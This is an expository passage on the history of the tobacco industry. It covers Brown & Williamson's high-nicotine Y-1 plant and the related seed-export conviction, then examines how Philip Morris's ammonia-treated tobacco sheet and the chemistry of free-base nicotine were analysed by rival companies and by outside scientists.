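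The FDA then learned that Y-1 had been growing in Brazil and that Brown & Williamson had shipped it to the United States. The company changed its account at a meeting at FDA headquarters on 17 June. According to Kessler, its representatives did so when officials confronted them with the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accuses Company of High-Nicotine Plot* (1998) reported that Brown & Williamson had asked for the meeting after hearing how much the investigators knew, which is compatible with Kessler's account.

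At that meeting the company acknowledged that it had bred and grown Y-1, and said it had 3.5 to 4 million pounds of the leaf in storage. If a cigarette holds 0.7 grams of tobacco and a tenth of that is Y-1, the stock was enough for more than 20 billion cigarettes, or over a billion packs, far more than anyone would need for an experiment.

Kessler later saw company papers showing that Brown & Williamson had begun to back away from Y-1 that spring. Several days after the tobacco executives testified in April, some Brown & Williamson officials wrote to colleagues in Brazil that they no longer had a "requirement" for the leaf. Another document listed ways to use up the stock in blends. Kessler told Congress about the plant on 21 June, four days after the company's admission.

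### The seed-export case

Exporting tobacco seed from the United States required a permit until Congress repealed the law in 1991. On 7 January 1998, the Department of Justice charged DNA Plant Technology with one misdemeanour, conspiring to break that law. It alleged that between 1984 and 1991, employees of DNA Plant Technology and the tobacco company had sent Y-1 and other tobacco seed to Brazil and several other countries by air express and courier, and had smuggled seed on their persons when they travelled to Brazil. It also alleged that DNA Plant Technology had knowingly concealed its contract and the exports from the FDA in 1994.

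Wigand had described some of the smuggling in a 1995 deposition. He said Philip Fisher, then head of Brown & Williamson's leaf-blending group, took seeds to Brazil "several times" in cigarette packs. Fisher declined to comment, and the company said there was nothing improper about its part in the shipments. Wigand's details should be treated with caution because he was in a bitter legal dispute with Brown & Williamson at the time. But a scientist who had worked on the project was also cooperating with prosecutors, who had granted the scientist immunity.

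DNA Plant Technology pleaded guilty on 23 January 1998 and agreed to cooperate with the wider investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Plant Company Pleads Guilty in Tobacco Fraud Investigation* (1998). That September, Judge Norma Holloway Johnson fined it $100,000, half the $200,000 maximum reported in the Seattle Times' *Company Fined Over Export Of High-Nicotine Tobacco Seeds* (1998). The company's conviction was the first criminal conviction in the government's investigation of the industry.

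The conviction confirmed a conspiracy to export seed illegally, but it did not establish why Brown & Williamson wanted Y-1. Prosecutors alleged that the tobacco company wanted leaf it could use "to control and manipulate the nicotine levels in its cigarettes", but exporting seed without a permit was an offence whatever the reason. Brown & Williamson was not a defendant, and the charge referred to it only as an unnamed, unindicted co-conspirator.

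Brown & Williamson replied in 1998 that there was "nothing secretive" about the development of Y-1. Its patent filings partly support this, since a company that wanted to keep a plant entirely secret would not describe it to a patent office. But the denial in May 1994 is hard to explain if the project was open.

Brown & Williamson also kept using Y-1 longer than it had led people to expect. In 1994 it said it had stopped putting Y-1 in the five varieties. In February 1998 the Associated Press reported that it had resumed, and the company replied that it would stop in 1999. One report about Souza Cruz, a Brazilian company that sold Brown & Williamson tons of tobacco a year, drew on interviews with former Souza Cruz scientists and 18 growers, according to the Media Awareness Project's *B&W Still Using High-Nicotine Leaf*. Souza Cruz said it had stopped using high-nicotine varieties in 1994.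 Even after Y-1 became public knowledge, smokers could not tell whether a new pack contained it.

### Sandefur's defence

Thomas Sandefur, Brown & Williamson's chief executive, told Congress in June 1994 that Y-1 had left the cigarettes' nicotine delivery essentially unchanged and that the company was trying to improve flavour. Brown & Williamson later said in comments to the FDA that it had never used Y-1 in commercial cigarettes to raise nicotine relative to tar.

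Sandefur's claim about delivery may well be true, and it was the easiest part of the defence to check, by comparing the varieties' nicotine yields before and after Brown & Williamson introduced Y-1. If the yields had stayed the same, he would have been right about the cigarettes, but that result would have fitted two quite different reasons for using Y-1 equally well.

The company may have been replacing some leaf with other leaf and happened to have a lot of Y-1, or it may have been using Y-1 to keep nicotine from falling. Suppose a cigarette yields 15 milligrams of tar and 1 milligram of nicotine, and the maker cuts the tar to 10 milligrams. If nicotine falls in proportion, it drops to 0.67 milligrams. Tobacco with 50 percent more nicotine would bring it back to about 1 milligram. The maker could then truthfully say that nicotine was unchanged, although the smoker would be getting 50 percent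 more nicotine for each milligram of tar.

Brown & Williamson also claimed that it had not raised the ratio of nicotine to tar. If that was true, the company was not using Y-1 in the five varieties to keep nicotine up as tar came down. Two of the five were not light cigarettes, which fits the company's account a little better than the FDA's. The varieties on sale are therefore fairly weak evidence that the company was using Y-1 in this way.

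The evidence about why Brown & Williamson developed the plant is much stronger. Company officials told the FDA that Y-1 was a "blending tool" for making cigarettes with less tar but no less nicotine. The FDA noted that the company did not dispute this goal and had implicitly conceded making prototypes with higher nicotine-to-tar ratios and trying them on consumer panels. In January 1998 the company told the Los Angeles Times that it had hoped to lower tar without automatically lowering nicotine.

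Flavour alone is a poor explanation for Y-1. High-nicotine tobacco usually tasted bad, and Brown & Williamson presented Y-1's acceptable taste as an exception. A breeder who cared only about flavour would have had little reason to start with a wild tobacco too harsh to smoke. Sandefur could still argue, as Campbell had about Ultima, that a low-tar cigarette needs the nicotine for taste, and a cigarette with less tar might also have been less harmful. Either way, the company was choosing how much nicotine its customers got, though Y-1 does not show whether it wanted that nicotine for its taste or for its effect on the brain.

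## Marlboro and ammonia: what rival companies found and public scientists missed

Ammonia was harder than Y-1 to hide from other cigarette companies. Philip Morris treated some of the tobacco in Marlboro with an ammonia compound, and by 1973 chemists at R.J. Reynolds had noticed that Marlboro's smoke was unusually alkaline. The chemists had worked largely from cigarettes that anyone could buy, but scientists outside the industry seem to have missed what Reynolds found.

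Ammonia makes smoke less acidic, so more of the nicotine takes its free-base form, which has no attached proton. Free-base nicotine evaporates more easily and crosses membranes more readily. This chemistry alone does not show that the amounts of ammonia in commercial cigarettes changed what a smoker absorbed, which the companies disputed.

### How ammonia got into the tobacco sheet

Philip Morris seems to have started with a manufacturing problem. In the early 1950s it wanted to save money by turning stems and dust into reconstituted tobacco. The factory cooked and ground the scraps in water, spread the slurry on a moving steel belt, dried it in a tunnel and scraped off the sheet. Grinding releases some of the tobacco's own pectin, the substance that sets jam, and this glues the sheet together. But Howard Spielberg, who managed the company's flavour group until 1993, told the Wall Street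 Journal's Alix Freedman that the early sheet "just fell apart during processing". Freedman (1995) reported in *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* that the company's remedy was diammonium phosphate (DAP), an odourless white powder.

Brown & Williamson described the process in a draft *History of Ammonia Technology*, which its staff apparently wrote for a company handbook. Philip Morris cooked the slurry with DAP and added more ammonia as needed to keep releasing pectin. This freed most of the pectin and made a very strong sheet. It also shifted the taste of the smoke towards burley and added what the draft called "barnyard notes".

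The dates are uncertain. According to Brown & Williamson's draft, the sheet contained DAP from its development in the early 1950s, while Philip Morris said it introduced DAP in the 1960s. According to a Reynolds chronology that Kessler discussed in his testimony for the Department of Justice, Philip Morris started using ammoniated tobacco in 1965 and used more of it until 1974. In *The secret and soul of Marlboro*, Stevenson and Proctor (2008) argue that Philip Morris was using ammonia to free nicotine by the early 1960s, and that it discovered the effect while studying the sheet already in Marlboro. Brown & Williamson was reconstructing a competitor's history, so its date is probably the least reliable.

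Philip Morris also used ammonia compounds for other purposes. From the early 1970s until about the end of 1987, it expanded some of its American tobacco with ammonium carbonate. In 1973 it began using a cheaper sheet made by a papermaking process, which eventually supplied about 70 percent of the reconstituted tobacco in its blends, and at some point it also added DAP to that sheet. It used ammonium carbonate to help remove nicotine from tobacco for its denicotinised brands. Knowing only that Philip Morris was buying ammonia was therefore not enough to tell whether the company wanted to strengthen nicotine's effect or remove almost all the nicotine.

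### What Reynolds measured

Reynolds wanted to know why Marlboro was gaining on Winston. Claude Teague, who worked for Reynolds, set out an answer in a report dated 2 October 1973 and stamped "Secret". *How Tobacco Companies Free-base Nicotine* (Landman, 2001) reproduces extracts. Reynolds had gathered past and current data on its own and its competitors' brands and looked for physical and chemical differences that matched recent sales. Smoke pH stood out because smoke from Marlboro, and to a lesser degree from Brown & Williamson's menthol brand Kool, was consistently more alkaline than smoke from Reynolds's brands and the other significant competitors. Teague concluded that this was "deliberate and controlled".

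The next step was to estimate free nicotine. Teague wrote that at a smoke pH of 6.0 or below, the smoker absorbs essentially all the nicotine relatively slowly, and that above 6.0 a growing share is free. Multiplying that share by the nicotine yield gives the amount of free nicotine. By the standard formula, a pH rise of half a unit roughly triples the free share. Reynolds estimated that Marlboro's smoke had almost three times as much free nicotine as Winston's, even though Marlboro had lower tar and nicotine figures.

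Teague reached much the same ratio by looking at how the two brands had changed. Tar and nicotine had fallen by about two-thirds in both brands over the years. Winston's free nicotine had also fallen by two-thirds, but Marlboro's had stayed about the same, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ammonia Revealed As 'Marlboro Secret'*. Marlboro in 1973 had about as much free nicotine as Winston had before its decline, so Winston by then had about a third of Marlboro's level. Both comparisons depend on the same kind of calculation from pH, so they don't independently confirm each other.

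The threefold estimate therefore depends on how well pH predicts free nicotine, and the companies do not seem to have agreed about that. A Brown & Williamson note of January 1980, initialled by C.F. Gregory, compared the 85-millimetre Marlboro with Merit:

| Cigarette | Nicotine yield (mg) | Free nicotine (mg) | Share that was free | Smoke pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro 85 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 5.9 |
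| Merit | 0.64 | 0.32 | 50.0% | 6.4 |

These figures can't be on the same scale as Teague's. Teague thought almost no nicotine was free at a pH of 5.9, but Brown & Williamson counted well over a quarter as free. Teague also treated 35 micrograms of free nicotine per cigarette as a notable amount, and Brown & Williamson's figure for Marlboro was more than nine times that. Each company's numbers may have been good enough for ranking brands that its own laboratory had tested in the same way, but they are not reliable estimates of how much free nicotine a smoker inhaled.

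Gregory also wrote that, in theory, smokers would find little difference in "physiological satisfaction" between the two cigarettes. Someone wrote "sensory impact?" and "pharmacological" beside the word "physiological", so at least one person at the company evidently wondered whether it referred to how the smoke felt or what the nicotine did. Gregory concluded that Brown & Williamson knew enough to "build" a low-tar cigarette with as much free nicotine as a Marlboro.

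### Did ammonia sell Marlboro?

A chart in Teague's report showed that every brand surveyed with more than about 35 micrograms of free nicotine had gained market share over the period. According to the later Reynolds chronology, Philip Morris's growing use of ammonia from 1965 to 1974 coincided with a dramatic rise in its sales. At the 1998 trial of Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry, the state's lawyers showed jurors Reynolds documents on both points.

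The correlation may well be real, but it is poor evidence of cause. Reynolds started with brands that were selling well and looked for properties that set them apart. If a laboratory compares enough properties, one will probably match sales by chance. Reynolds would have needed to test the idea on brands it had not already examined.

Much else about Marlboro had changed. Philip Morris relaunched it in 1954 in a red and white box, with cowboys in the advertisements, and made the cowboy its only "Marlboro Man" in 1963. In a draft history, Brown & Williamson credited a "masterful advertising campaign" in the same paragraph as the new sheet. In 1975, a Philip Morris researcher attributed the brand's growth largely to its popularity with young smokers, according to *Tobacco Industry Quotes and Facts*, a fact sheet from the anti-smoking group SWAT. Brown & Williamson later found that the sugar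 content of the American Marlboro blend had also risen, from 9.5 percent before 1953 to 12.3 percent by the end of 1956.

The two rivals linked Marlboro's growth to different changes. Reynolds pointed to the increase in ammonia that began in 1965. Brown & Williamson thought the "explosive growth" coincided with the cheaper papermaking sheet, which Philip Morris introduced in 1973. It suspected that the original sheet was "too much of a good thing" until Philip Morris began mixing it with the milder papermaking sheet. Marlboro's sales rose for so long that almost any change to the cigarette would have coincided with some of the growth.

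Merit's sales are evidence against the simple theory that free nicotine alone explained Marlboro's success. By Brown & Williamson's own figures, Merit delivered almost exactly as much free nicotine as Marlboro, but it never came close to Marlboro's sales.

Reynolds's experience with Camel also fits the theory poorly. The company put ammoniated tobacco in Camel Filters in 1974 and afterwards recorded "better market performance". But a 1974 company memo reported little difference in smoke pH between Camel Filters and Winstons, which were still untreated, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco witness says ammonia just for taste*. If ammonia helped Camel, it may have done so through flavour. Comparing Camel Filters before and after the change would have been more informative than comparing two different brands.

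Channing Robertson, a Stanford chemical engineer who testified for Minnesota, claimed more broadly that the order in which companies adopted ammonia matched their market shares in 1998. This is weak evidence because there were only a handful of companies. Big companies can also more easily afford to develop a new process, so size may have led to ammonia use rather than the reverse.

The sales argument is more useful as evidence of what executives believed. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson both spent money copying Marlboro's tobacco, presumably because they expected customers to prefer it. Testing that belief would have required selling two versions of Marlboro that differed only in ammonia, and only Philip Morris could have made them.

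### Brown & Williamson and the "soul of Marlboro"

Brown & Williamson learned more than Reynolds about the sheet itself. The company's draft history reports that pieces of Philip Morris's sheet, picked out of finished cigarettes, contained more nicotine than any other part of the blend, often twice as much. The sheet had drawn nicotine out of the tobacco around it. Freedman described another experiment in which the free nicotine in the sheet almost tripled once the sheet was inside a Marlboro. The nicotine had only moved within the cigarette, so the total did not increase.

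An outsider could have done the first of these experiments with tweezers and an ordinary nicotine test, but would have needed to know which shreds were sheet and to have a reason to test them separately.

Brown & Williamson's chemists took years to understand why Philip Morris's brands had an unusually wide gap between total sugars and reducing sugars, the kind that reacts readily with ammonia. The blends turned out to be high in sucrose, or table sugar, which hardly reacts with ammonia. The sucrose therefore survived in the tobacco and made the burley smoke less alkaline, which improved the taste. The sugars were easy to measure, but only people who already understood what ammonia was doing in the sheet could interpret the result. The sucrose also complicates the idea that Philip Morris simply wanted smoke to be as alkaline as possible, since the company was adding an ingredient that had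 the opposite effect.

Philip Morris never fully replaced the DAP-treated sheet with the cheaper kind. Brown & Williamson took this as a sign that the treated sheet was the "soul of Marlboro", and it developed a copy called CPCL and bought a factory to make it.

In February 1991 Brown & Williamson issued *Root Technology: A Handbook for Leaf Blenders and Product Developers*. Kessler understood "root technology" to be code for ammonia technology. According to Freedman, the 54-page handbook covered competitors' products as well as the company's own. Brown & Williamson was adding ammonia-releasing chemicals to "almost all" of its brands other than menthols. The handbook explained that added ammonia reacts with nicotine salts in the tobacco and releases free nicotine. It called ammonia an "impact booster" (impact is roughly the kick a smoker feels from the smoke) and DAP a "satisfaction promoter"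 as well.

The handbook also gives the share of the tobacco's nicotine that reached the smoke. An experimental cigarette made entirely of CPCL transferred 22 percent, compared with the normal 12 to 15 percent. Nobody was selling cigarettes made entirely of sheet, but the company also tried 9 percent CPCL in a blend and found "higher impact" than in the same blend without it. If transfer rose in proportion to the amount of sheet, and the sheet held as much nicotine as the rest of the tobacco, 9 percent CPCL would raise the nicotine in smoke by only about 4 to 8 percent. The higher impact might have come from more of the nicotine being free, or from a change in taste.

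A second report followed in October 1992 as part of a project whose stated aim was "beating Marlboro". The report covered Marlboro's sugars, moisture-retaining additives and filter ventilation as well as its ammonia. Brown & Williamson's scientists concluded that ammonia technology "remains the key factor" in making Marlboro distinctive.

The public learned of these findings slowly. Jeffrey Wigand, the former Brown & Williamson scientist, was one of the first to tell the FDA that companies used ammonia to free nicotine, and the agency later obtained the handbook. Kessler quoted from it in Congress in June 1994 without naming the company. The Wall Street Journal named the company on 18 October 1995 and described both reports in detail. The following year, Freedman won a Pulitzer Prize for the paper's tobacco coverage.

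### Flavour, smoothness and a stronger sheet

The companies said they used ammonia for ordinary manufacturing reasons. After the FDA's visit in May 1994, Brown & Williamson's law firm wrote that DAP was used primarily to improve taste and body and reduce irritation. The firm conceded that DAP also increased nicotine delivery, but called this "an incidental effect". By October 1995 Brown & Williamson was saying that ammonia in processing did not increase the amount of nicotine a smoker absorbed. Lorillard said it had tested DAP at higher levels than it used commercially and had seen no increase in nicotine transfer. Philip Morris said it used small amounts of ammonia compounds for reasons such as flavour, and that there was "no indication" they altered the amount of nicotine smokers inhaled.

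Robert Suber of Reynolds told Freedman that the company used "minuscule" amounts of ammonia to make the smoke smoother, and that almost all of it had reacted with the tobacco before anyone lit the cigarette. Suber also said Reynolds had no way to measure free nicotine, and called it "a theoretical thing". That may be literally true, since Teague had calculated free nicotine from pH, but Reynolds had taken the idea seriously enough to recommend copying Marlboro.

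Internal company documents, never meant for publication, support the flavour explanation well. Ammonia reacts with sugars to form compounds with their own taste. In a 1982 internal report, Charles Green of Reynolds wrote that ammoniated tobacco was less irritating and more "chocolate-like". He noted that people had used similar words to describe how Reynolds's cigarettes differed from its main competitor's, but that Reynolds did not know whether the difference gave that competitor an advantage. Brown & Williamson had patented a way of using urea to make a flue-cured blend taste more like an American one. The company's draft history is mostly about taste, and mentions the sheet's ability to attract nicotine as "another interesting property".

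Sheet-making explains why Philip Morris started using DAP, but not why its rivals did. Brown & Williamson's earlier sheet held together without chemical treatment, and a sheet made for the Canadian company Imasco sometimes used a separate binder. The handbook lists taste and the effect on nicotine as benefits, and Brown & Williamson must have wanted at least one of these, because it developed CPCL to match Philip Morris's product.

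The denials mostly concerned the amount of nicotine, but the handbook's main claim concerned its form. If ammonia increased the share of free nicotine without changing the total, Philip Morris could truthfully say that smokers inhaled no more nicotine. Jack Henningfield, a government pharmacologist, pointed out that the smoking machine would not detect such a change because it measures only total nicotine.

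### How much rivals could learn from bought cigarettes

Like Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, other cigarette companies studied their competitors closely. *Cigarette company trade secrets are not secret* (Velicer, Lempert and Glantz, 2015) analysed 100 reverse-engineering reports from tobacco company archives, dated from 1937 to 2001. The reports covered 142 measurements, including tobacco types, additives, flavourings and the chemistry of the smoke. They went to 564 employees, including some in marketing and legal departments.

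These reports are selected examples from files released through lawsuits, so the study doesn't show how often reverse engineering failed or gave the wrong answer. But it does show that companies routinely took apart competitors' cigarettes and that many people read the results. A company could hardly expect to keep the makeup of its cigarettes secret from competitors for long, which later became an argument against letting it withhold the same facts from the public.

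A laboratory could therefore measure much of Marlboro's "secret": the ammonia in the tobacco, the pH of the smoke, the sugars, and the nicotine in each part of the blend. To interpret the results, it also needed money, people who knew how factories make tobacco sheet, and measurements going back years. Reynolds compared current brands with historical data, and Brown & Williamson could trace Marlboro's sugar content back to the early 1950s. Someone who tested a single pack in 1973 would have found some ammonia in it, but not that the amount had been rising since 1965.

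The rivals also had information they couldn't have obtained by analyzing the cigarettes. Brown & Williamson's draft history mentions which Philip Morris factories were still expanding tobacco with ammonium carbonate in the last days of that process, and where Philip Morris had obtained its papermaking process. Some of this presumably came from suppliers and the trade.

### Why public scientists missed it

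Public scientists could have measured smoke pH with a method that Reynolds's own chemists had published. In *A New Technique For Determining The pH Of Whole Tobacco Smoke*, Sensabaugh and Cundiff (1967) passed each puff over a moist electrode and recorded the pH as the cigarette burned. Most earlier methods dissolved the condensate from several cigarettes in water, which left out the gases. Because pH is strictly defined only for solutions, the two chemists used the term for the effect of smoke on a film of water under fixed conditions.

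Their results show why an outsider would not have traced a high reading directly to ammonia. Each range below gives the average lowest and average highest readings during smoking.

| Cigarette | Smoke pH |
|---|---|
| Flue-cured, no filter | 5.70–5.84 |
| Blended, ordinary filter | 5.91–6.09 |
| Blended, charcoal filter | 6.15–6.33 |
| Burley with casing (a sauce of sugars and flavourings), no filter | 6.36–6.77 |
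| Burley without casing, no filter | 6.62–7.14 |

A company could raise smoke pH without adding ammonia by using more burley, less casing or a charcoal filter. Kool may be an example. Teague grouped it with Marlboro in 1973 because of its high pH, but Kool was a menthol, and Brown & Williamson's 1991 handbook described ammonia as an additive for its non-menthol brands. If that was also true in 1973, something else had raised Kool's pH.

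Official reports also gave scientists little reason to look. The Surgeon General's report of 1979 said that American cigarettes have little free nicotine, according to David Townsend of Reynolds, who cited it in the company's defence at the Minnesota trial. A table note in U.S. Surgeon General (1981) classed ammonia as not toxic in the smoke of blended American cigarettes, because that smoke has a pH below 6.5 and the ammonia is present only in protonated form. That may be a reasonable generalisation about toxicity, but it hides differences in free nicotine between brands. Brown & Williamson's 1980 pH readings for Marlboro and Merit were both under 6.5, yet the company estimated that 29 percent of the nicotine was free in one and 50 percent in the other.

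In October 1978 the federal Office on Smoking and Health asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test American cigarettes. The laboratory measured tar, nicotine, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in the smoke of 121 brands. Like the FTC's tests, these measurements could not have shown how much of the nicotine was free.

Scientists who measured ammonia would have found it in every cigarette, because tobacco contains it naturally. Brown & Williamson's writers joked that the history of ammonia technology began with Columbus. Flue-cured tobacco straight from the market also contains small amounts of the compounds that ammonia forms with sugars. An unusually high level would have been a better clue, but to recognize it, an outsider would have had to know the normal level for that blend.

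Outsiders also had no untreated Marlboro to compare with the treated one. Brown & Williamson could make the same blend with and without CPCL and ask people to smoke both. A university laboratory could have compared Marlboro with a cigarette from Liggett, the one large American maker that apparently did not use ammonia technology, but the two cigarettes would also have differed in leaf, sugar and filter.

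The published methods, the official statements and the natural ammonia are all documented, but it is an inference that they explain why public scientists missed what Reynolds found. The official view of free nicotine probably discouraged some scientists, and the lack of an untreated Marlboro for comparison would have hindered anyone who suspected something. Motive may have mattered more than either. Reynolds was losing customers to Marlboro and badly wanted to know why, while most public scientists studying cigarettes were trying to find out what made smoke harmful.

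Patents could have helped public scientists. Brown & Williamson said in 1995 that patent filings had put its industry's use of ammonia on public record for over 25 years, and its draft history cites a Lorillard patent as giving "full details" of how treated sheet takes up nicotine. But a reader could not have learned from patents which brands contained treated tobacco or how much.

Outside laboratories have since measured ammonia in commercial cigarettes. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* reports levels in brands sold in Japan. *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke* describes how to measure it in the smoke and notes that people still often debate why manufacturers add it.

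## Does ammonia change the nicotine a smoker gets?

Reynolds and Brown & Williamson believed that ammonia gave Marlboro's smoke more kick. Ammonia could do this by moving more nicotine from the tobacco into the smoke, or by changing the nicotine into its free-base form, which acts faster. Experiments have found little sign of either effect at the ammonia levels typical of American cigarettes. But the experiments covered a fairly narrow range of cigarettes, and chemists still don't agree on how to measure free-base nicotine in smoke.

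### The chemistry of free-base nicotine

In smoke, a nicotine molecule is usually either free-base or protonated, which means that it carries an extra proton and a positive charge. Ammonia is a stronger base than nicotine, about 20 times stronger in water, so it can take the proton and leave the nicotine free:

NH₃ + NicH⁺ → NH₄⁺ + Nic

In water, the share of nicotine that is free depends on the pH:

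free fraction = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH))

The pKa is the pH at which half the nicotine is free. It is 8.01 at 25°C, according to Chen (2006), *The Gas/Particle Partitioning of Ammonia and Nicotine in Mainstream Tobacco Smoke*, a thesis from the research group of the Oregon chemist James Pankow. With a pKa of 8.0, the formula gives a free share of 50 percent at pH 8, 9 percent at pH 7 and 1 percent at pH 6. The free share in ordinary smoke should therefore be small, but a modest rise in pH could multiply it several times.

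### Checking Brown & Williamson's figures

Brown & Williamson's 1980 comparison of Marlboro and Merit gave a smoke pH and a free share of nicotine for each brand, so readers can check the share against the pH. For Marlboro, at pH 5.9, the exponent is 8.0 − 5.9 = 2.1. Since 10^2.1 is about 126, the free share is 1/127, or 0.8 percent. For Merit, at pH 6.4, the exponent is 1.6 and the free share is about 2.5 percent.

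| | Marlboro 85 | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke pH | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Total nicotine (mg) | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Free share, Brown & Williamson | 28.7% | 50.0% |
| Free share, formula | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Free nicotine, Brown & Williamson (mg) | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Free nicotine, formula (mg) | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The company's figures for the share of nicotine that was free are 36 times the formula's for Marlboro and 20 times for Merit. By the company's figures, the two cigarettes delivered equal amounts of free nicotine, but by the formula, Merit delivered about 70 percent more than Marlboro.

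Brown & Williamson's figures for pH and free nicotine seem to have come from two measurements that don't belong on the same scale. Nicotine in water is 28.7 percent free at a pH of about 7.6 and 50 percent free at 8.0, and both pH values are 1.6 or 1.7 units above those the company reported. The gap is so steady that the company probably did not just make an arithmetic mistake.

A common industry method could have produced the gap. Chemists dissolved the smoke particles in water and shook the solution with an equal volume of chloroform, which dissolves free-base nicotine but not protonated nicotine. They counted the nicotine that ended up in the chloroform as "extractable". As Chen points out, the extraction itself disturbs the balance between the two forms. When chloroform removes free-base nicotine from the water, some of the remaining protonated nicotine loses protons, becomes free-base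 and dissolves in the chloroform too.

If free-base nicotine became 45 times as concentrated in the chloroform as in the water, and the water stayed at the pH the company reported, the method would count 26 percent of Marlboro's nicotine and 52 percent of Merit's as free. The 45 is only a value that fits, but the fact that it comes close for both cigarettes supports this explanation. Brown & Williamson may have used some other method, but its "free nicotine" looks more like the amount a solvent could extract than the amount that was free in the smoke.

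### Why laboratories disagree

Smoke pH is itself a questionable measure because smoke is only about 10 percent water. According to the FDA memo *Effects of Increases of Ammonia and Other Basic Compounds on the Transfer* (Jeong-Im, 2015), chemists can dissolve the smoke in water, draw it over a wet electrode, or measure the free share of nicotine and calculate the pH from it. Results from different methods are not comparable. In one study, the wet electrode read about 0.9 units higher than the water extract of the same cigarettes' smoke. By the formula relating pH to free nicotine, that difference alone changes the estimate of free nicotine about eightfold.

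Pankow inferred the share of free-base nicotine in smoke particles from how much nicotine evaporates from them, since only the free-base form evaporates. In 2001 he proposed converting that share into an "effective pH", the pH at which water would give the same share. In 2003 he and his colleagues reported free-base shares of 1 to 38 percent in commercial brands. The highest corresponds to an effective pH of about 7.8, whereas the usual estimate for blended and flue-cured cigarettes had been a smoke pH of 5.5 to 6.2 and a free-base share of less than 3 percent.

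If those results are right, brands differ far more than the official reports had suggested, but ammonia may not be the reason. Burley tobacco, charcoal filters and ventilation are also associated with higher smoke pH. Chen cites a 1981 experiment by Klus and colleagues on cigarettes that differed only in tip ventilation. As ventilation rose from zero to 70 percent, the pH of the fifth puff rose from 6.48 to 7.17, and the researchers estimated that the free share of nicotine rose from 4 to 17 percent.

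Newer measurements have not settled how much of the nicotine in smoke is free. *Direct Extraction and Determination of Free Nicotine in Cigarette Smoke* reports free shares of 39.1 to 88.8 percent in 38 cigarettes, so its lowest result is above Pankow's highest. Most of the 38 were Virginia cigarettes, which use flue-cured tobacco and would normally have fairly acidic smoke, so the difference seems more likely to come from the method than from the cigarettes.

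A 2026 review, *Research Progress on Nicotine Control Methods in Tobacco Products*, describes an experiment in which researchers used hydrochloric acid to lower the pH of cut tobacco from 5.19 to 4.23. The free share of its nicotine fell from 14.06 to 6.96 percent. The formula predicts a starting share of about 0.15 percent and a ninefold fall. This mismatch isn't surprising, because the researchers measured the pH of the tobacco. The result still supports the general rule that more acid means less free nicotine. For now, measurements of free nicotine are more useful for ranking cigarettes within one laboratory than for estimating how much a smoker inhales.

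### Evidence that ammonia can strengthen smoke

Pankow and colleagues showed in 1997 that the basic reaction works in tobacco smoke. When they exposed smoke particles to ammonia gas, the nicotine in the surrounding gas could rise more than a hundredfold. If evaporation is proportional to the share of nicotine that is free, less than 1 percent was free at the start. But a cigarette maker can't add ammonia as freely as a chemist can, because people have to be able to stand the smoke.

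Ammonia could also act before the nicotine reaches the smoke. Free-base nicotine vaporises at a lower temperature than most nicotine salts. Chen reproduces Brown & Williamson figures showing that 20 percent of the nicotine transfers to smoke from the free base, compared with 7.4 percent from the citrate salt. If ammonia breaks up salts in the tobacco, it might therefore send more nicotine into the smoke.

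Company tests on people mostly measured how strong the smoke felt. In a 1966 study at British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent, a panel's ratings of strength did not follow the total nicotine in the smoke. The panel did tend to rate the cigarettes with the most extractable nicotine as the strongest. Ten years later, Hirji and Wood fitted an equation to measurements of impact:

impact = 1.8 + 59.7 × extractable nicotine + 9.7 × other nicotine − 0.115 × pressure drop

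Nicotine is measured in milligrams per puff, and the pressure drop, in centimetres, measures how hard the cigarette is to draw on. A milligram of extractable nicotine adds about six times as much impact as a milligram of the rest of the nicotine. Making another 0.01 milligrams per puff extractable would raise impact by 0.5 without changing total nicotine.

Impact is different from absorption. *An Analytical Perspective on Determination of Free Base Nicotine in E-Liquids* quotes a definition of impact as a "sudden, sharp but short lived sensation" at the back of the throat. Free-base nicotine may cause this by evaporating from the smoke and settling in the upper airway, so a smoker could feel a stronger hit without nicotine reaching the brain any sooner. A British American Tobacco report linked the stronger response to "nicotine reaching the brain more quickly", but ratings of strength alone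 can't show that.

Philip Morris also measured smokers' brain waves. On 24 June 1994, three days after Kessler told Congress that ammonia frees nicotine, a summary by the company's researcher Frank Gullotta went to its director of research. According to Kessler's Department of Justice testimony, Gullotta reported that adding base to the tobacco had increased brain-wave activity and the effects smokers noticed. He concluded that a higher pH left the amount of nicotine unchanged but put more of it in "a more physiologically effective form".

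This is probably the best evidence that free-base nicotine affects smokers more strongly, because changes in brain waves are harder to attribute to taste. But Kessler quoted Gullotta's conclusions without the number of smokers, the size of the effects or the amount of base. If Gullotta used much more base than Philip Morris put in its commercial cigarettes, he showed that added base can strengthen nicotine's effect, but not that it did so in Marlboros.

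Measurements of nicotine vapour suggest that the amount of base matters. In 1997 a researcher named Braem treated tobacco with different bases and measured the share of the smoke's nicotine that was initially in the gas. DAP, the ammonia compound that Philip Morris used in its sheet, raised the pH of the tobacco from 5.30 to 6.40, which by the formula would multiply the free share by about 12. But the share of nicotine in the gas rose only from 1.60 to 2.03 percent, less than the standard deviation of 0.54 points for the untreated cigarettes. Evidently most of the change in the tobacco did not carry over to the smoke.

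Chen compared eleven cigarette brands and two cigar-like products and found that those with more ammonia in their smoke tended to have a larger share of their nicotine in the gas. This gives some support for an effect, but the products differed in much besides ammonia. In a 1999 study of vapour from several types of cigarette, including some treated with ammonium carbonate or urea, Cochran and colleagues found no link between smoke pH and the share of nicotine in the gas.

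### Changing the ammonia and keeping the cigarette

The obvious experiment is to make the same cigarette with and without the additive. Callicutt and colleagues did this in 2006 with Marlboro Lights. They kept the tobaccos, filter and paper the same, and reduced or removed the ammonia compounds in the reconstituted sheet. In two versions they also took out other additives. Jeong-Im reports these averages per cigarette, with pH readings from the wet electrode:

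| Version | Ammonia in tobacco (mg) | Ammonia in smoke (µg) | Nicotine in smoke (mg) | Smoke pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Marlboro Lights | 2.10 | 14.9 | 0.82 | 6.27 |
| Less added ammonia | 1.75 | 12.8 | 0.80 | 6.32 |
| No added ammonia | 1.11 | 9.5 | 0.78 | 6.25 |
| No additives in the sheet | 1.07 | 8.8 | 0.81 | 6.26 |
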